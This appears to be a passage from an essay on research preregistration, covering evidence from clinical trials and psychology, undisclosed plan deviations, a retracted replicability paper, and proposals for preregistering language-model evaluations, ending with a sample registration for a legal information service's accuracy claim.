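Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have reported success, close to the old rate. This suggests, but doesn't show, that researchers before 2000 had switched outcomes.

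Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't establish cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They could rule out a move away from placebos as an explanation, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

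Kaplan and Irvin's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so those researchers can't have registered there before their trials began. They may still have registered before seeing any results, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration came before publication.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

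Good hypotheses alone can't explain the 96% success rate in ordinary papers. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis were true, about a fifth of such studies should fail to detect the effect. Some selection must have shaped the ordinary papers. But researchers weren't randomly assigned to the two formats, and those who choose a registered report may be testing claims they already doubt, so part of the gap may reflect the hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias and fewer false positives "a plausible factor", and the comparison supports little more than that.

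The result may also not carry over to ordinary preregistration, where no journal has reviewed the plan or promised to publish. The evidence there is mixed. The clearest evidence that flexible choices inflate results still comes from experimental work, namely the simulations by Simmons and colleagues and the resampled PHQ-9 data.

### Deviations that nobody mentions

A plan restrains researchers only if they follow it or admit where they didn't. Claesen and colleagues checked the articles that *Psychological Science* had published with a "Preregistered" badge from February 2015 to November 2017. The journal had not reviewed the plans. Of 38 plans, Claesen and colleagues set aside four because they couldn't tell which document was final, and seven because basic details such as the statistical analysis were missing.

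That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding data (12).

Many of the deviations were trivial, so this is not evidence that 24 studies were manipulated. One team, for example, reported that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. On the other hand, Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when a plan was too vague to show whether the study had followed it, which made vague plans look better than they were. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, in *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), found the same two problems, missing detail and undisclosed changes, across 300 studies. Plans written on more comprehensive templates were usually easier for someone else to carry out.

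The most embarrassing case concerned preregistration itself. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories trying to replicate 16 of their own new findings succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. They credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. The Center for Open Science titled its announcement of the paper *The reforms are working*.

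*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted by Jessica Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, cites a lack of preregistration for the analyses behind the main claim and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". According to *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer that led to the investigation, replicability was not the project's original outcome.

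Critics could establish this because the project's files were public. Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, searched the files for the pilot studies' registrations and found only a handful. The investigation still took more than seven months, even though two reviewers had complained before publication about missing detail on the pilots. Preregistration depends on someone comparing the plan with the paper, which usually doesn't happen.

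### Attempts in AI research

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted *The pre-registration experiment* in 2020 and *The pre-registration workshop* in 2021, after a small trial in computer vision. Reviewers judged a proposal by its arguments and experimental design, without results to compare. The organisers complained that the field rewards beating the best score, so negative results go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating them.

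Newer proposals deal with language models. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the combination. Her preregistration template therefore requires the exact model version, the full prompt, a rule for refused or malformed replies, and a history of what the researcher tried beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI tests, includes a question about whether a public, timestamped plan existed before the evaluation was built.

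A developer can run the whole test on a released model in private, see that it went well, and then preregister it. Drug trials don't have this problem because their data don't exist when the researchers register them. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study together with rules for which future models qualify, then running it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

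They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews written in 2020 came from AI, which should be none. The second was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as "hacked" if it was at least three percentage points too high. When a combination had produced a hacked result on one model, it failed to produce a false result on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also registered their own study in March 2026, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

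The three-point margin is small for 100 items. A model that labelled the diaries by coin flip would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues measured. Much of the protection may therefore come from lucky results failing to repeat, and new questions would provide that as well as a new model would. New questions are also the practical option if the developer wants to make a claim about the current model.

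*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information that people need, shows how much a small coding rule can matter. Its registered plan excluded empty replies, but the analysis counted GPT-5.2's empty replies as harmful omissions. Under the registered rule, one of the main hypotheses held for five of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2. Readers can see the change because the paper lists the registered analyses beside the actual ones. It also reports that a registered check on the grading was skipped.

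*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a stricter rule. Any recorded deviation from its plan made every claim in the study "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. The rule is honest, but it could tempt a less scrupulous team not to record small deviations.

### What an outsider can check

Many AI researchers commit to a plan without filing it in a public registry. Some use a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so someone who publishes the hash today can release the plan later and show that it is the same plan. How much this proves depends on who recorded the date:

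| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the paper saying the plan came first | Nothing | The plan's content and date |
| A hash with no independent date | The released plan matches the hash | When the researchers wrote the plan |
| A plan in the researchers' own version history | The order of changes shown there | That nobody rewrote the history before release |
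| A plan or hash with an outside timestamp | The plan existed on that date | That the researchers had seen no results and filed no rival plans |
| A public registration | The same, and whether the registry shows rival plans | That the researchers had seen no results |
| A registered report | The same, and that reviewers accepted the plan | That the researchers had seen no results |

The October 2026 study by Terven and colleagues belongs in the first row because they state that they specified five comparisons before the test. Moon hashed the hypotheses before the main run but calls the record "self-attested, not a public preregistration". An outside timestamp proves only that the plan existed before grading, and some of the model outputs already existed by then.

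In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their grading criteria in the version-control system git before collecting data, and argue that the history would show any tampering. Tampering is only sure to show if someone else has an early copy, because the owner of a git history can rewrite it and set the dates. Two of their other practices are worth copying. Their program checked the model's version after every call and stopped if it had changed, and they left flawed criteria in the registered file instead of editing them.

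*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is a good example of how to handle results that predate a preregistered plan. Its plan, hashed and dated 3 October 2026, lists three training runs from before that date and ten to be added afterwards, so a sceptical reader can consider only the ten later runs.

If plans are kept private, a developer could timestamp twenty of them, each with a different threshold, and reveal only the one that worked. Popular registries let researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to release it, so a public claim should be based on a plan that was public from the start.

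### A sample registration

Suppose a company runs a legal information service and wants to advertise that its system is "at least 95% correct when confident". It could register the following in December 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version identifier. The test program checks it after every call and stops if it changes. |
| Prompt | The full text, with all settings and any search tools. |
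| Confidence score | P(True), read in a new conversation that contains only the question, the answer and the registered wording. |
| Data split | Questions that customers send in January 2027, at most one per customer. A random draw puts 2,000 in the threshold-setting set and 2,500 in the test set. |
| Rule for the threshold | The lowest score at which the system answers at least 900 of the 2,000 threshold-setting questions and gets at most 3% of those answers wrong. If no score qualifies, the claim fails. |
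| Coding of replies | "I don't know", refusals and empty replies are abstentions. One answer with a doubt attached is an answer. Two or more alternative answers are one wrong answer. Two lawyers grade without seeing the scores, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Main measure | Selective risk on the test set, with an exact upper limit at 95% confidence. |
| Minimum coverage | 40% of the test set, or 1,000 answers. |
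| Sample size | All 4,500 questions. The company adds and removes none after the draw. |
| Failure | An upper limit above 5%, or coverage below 40%. The company publishes the result by 31 March 2027 either way. |
| Model updates | The result applies to this version only. If the version changes during the test, the company publishes the partial results and starts again with new questions. Each later version needs a new registration, threshold and test under the same rules. |
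| Earlier work | Every prompt and confidence score tried so far, with the results. |

If the system answers exactly 1,000 test questions, it can get at most 38 wrong (a measured accuracy of 96.2%) to support a claim of 95% accuracy. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass only about 4% of the time. One with a true error rate of 4% is accurate enough for the claim but would pass only about 41% of the time, and at 3% the chance rises to about 94%. The threshold rule therefore uses a target error rate of 3% instead of 5%. The company could set the target closer to 5% if it paid for more questions.

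The rule also requires 45% coverage on the threshold-setting set, compared with 40% on the test set. Without that margin, a system could fail on coverage because the test set happened to contain a few more hard questions.

The preregistration has to include the exact wording of the P(True) prompt, because Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can change the score. The company should also publish policy refusals separately from abstentions due to low confidence.

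If the system passes, the company can advertise the 95%, but it should print the coverage next to it.

### Objections

Developers can't name a good threshold for a new model in advance, but the sample registration requires only the rule for choosing one. They calculate the threshold from the threshold-setting set in January. Vaccaro allows other decisions of this kind, such as replacing questions that prove too easy in a pilot, provided the researcher writes down beforehand what result will trigger the change.

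The registration doesn't forbid browsing the results without a hypothesis, and it would do harm if it did. Someone browsing may discover that the model is confidently wrong about one area of law, and that may be the most useful finding of the test. The company should label the discovery as exploratory and check it on new questions before making a claim about it.

It is harder to show that the developer hadn't already seen the test. Hofman and colleagues' form includes a question about this, and Vaccaro's template has researchers confirm that data collection hasn't begun, but a developer can lie on either. With a public benchmark, no outsider can rule out a private trial run. The sample registration avoids this problem by using questions that customers haven't asked yet. The company could still run the test several times in January and report the best run, so an independent tester should hold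 the questions and run the system.

The claim "High-confidence answers will be at least 95% accurate" is too vague to preregister because it doesn't specify the confidence score, the threshold or the coverage. To check a plan for vagueness before filing it, a developer can give it to two strangers along with some invented results. If they disagree about whether the system passed, the plan needs more detail. Registering the scoring program along with the text removes most of the remaining ambiguity.

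Vaccaro also answers an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost lets people repeat an experiment until they like the result, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the versions they discarded. I would give Horton and colleagues' argument more weight where outsiders can run the system themselves, because a fresh test by a sceptic is better evidence of accuracy than any registration by the seller. But customers often can't run such a test, because the company doesn't release the confidence scores or grading 2,500 legal answers costs far more than a dollar.

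Finally, a company can register a poor target and meet it honestly. With a minimum coverage of 2% instead of 40%, the same service could decline 49 questions out of 50 and still pass, if the test were large enough. Preregistration would show customers that the company had chosen the 2% beforehand, but they would still have to notice the figure and decide whether such a service was useful to them.
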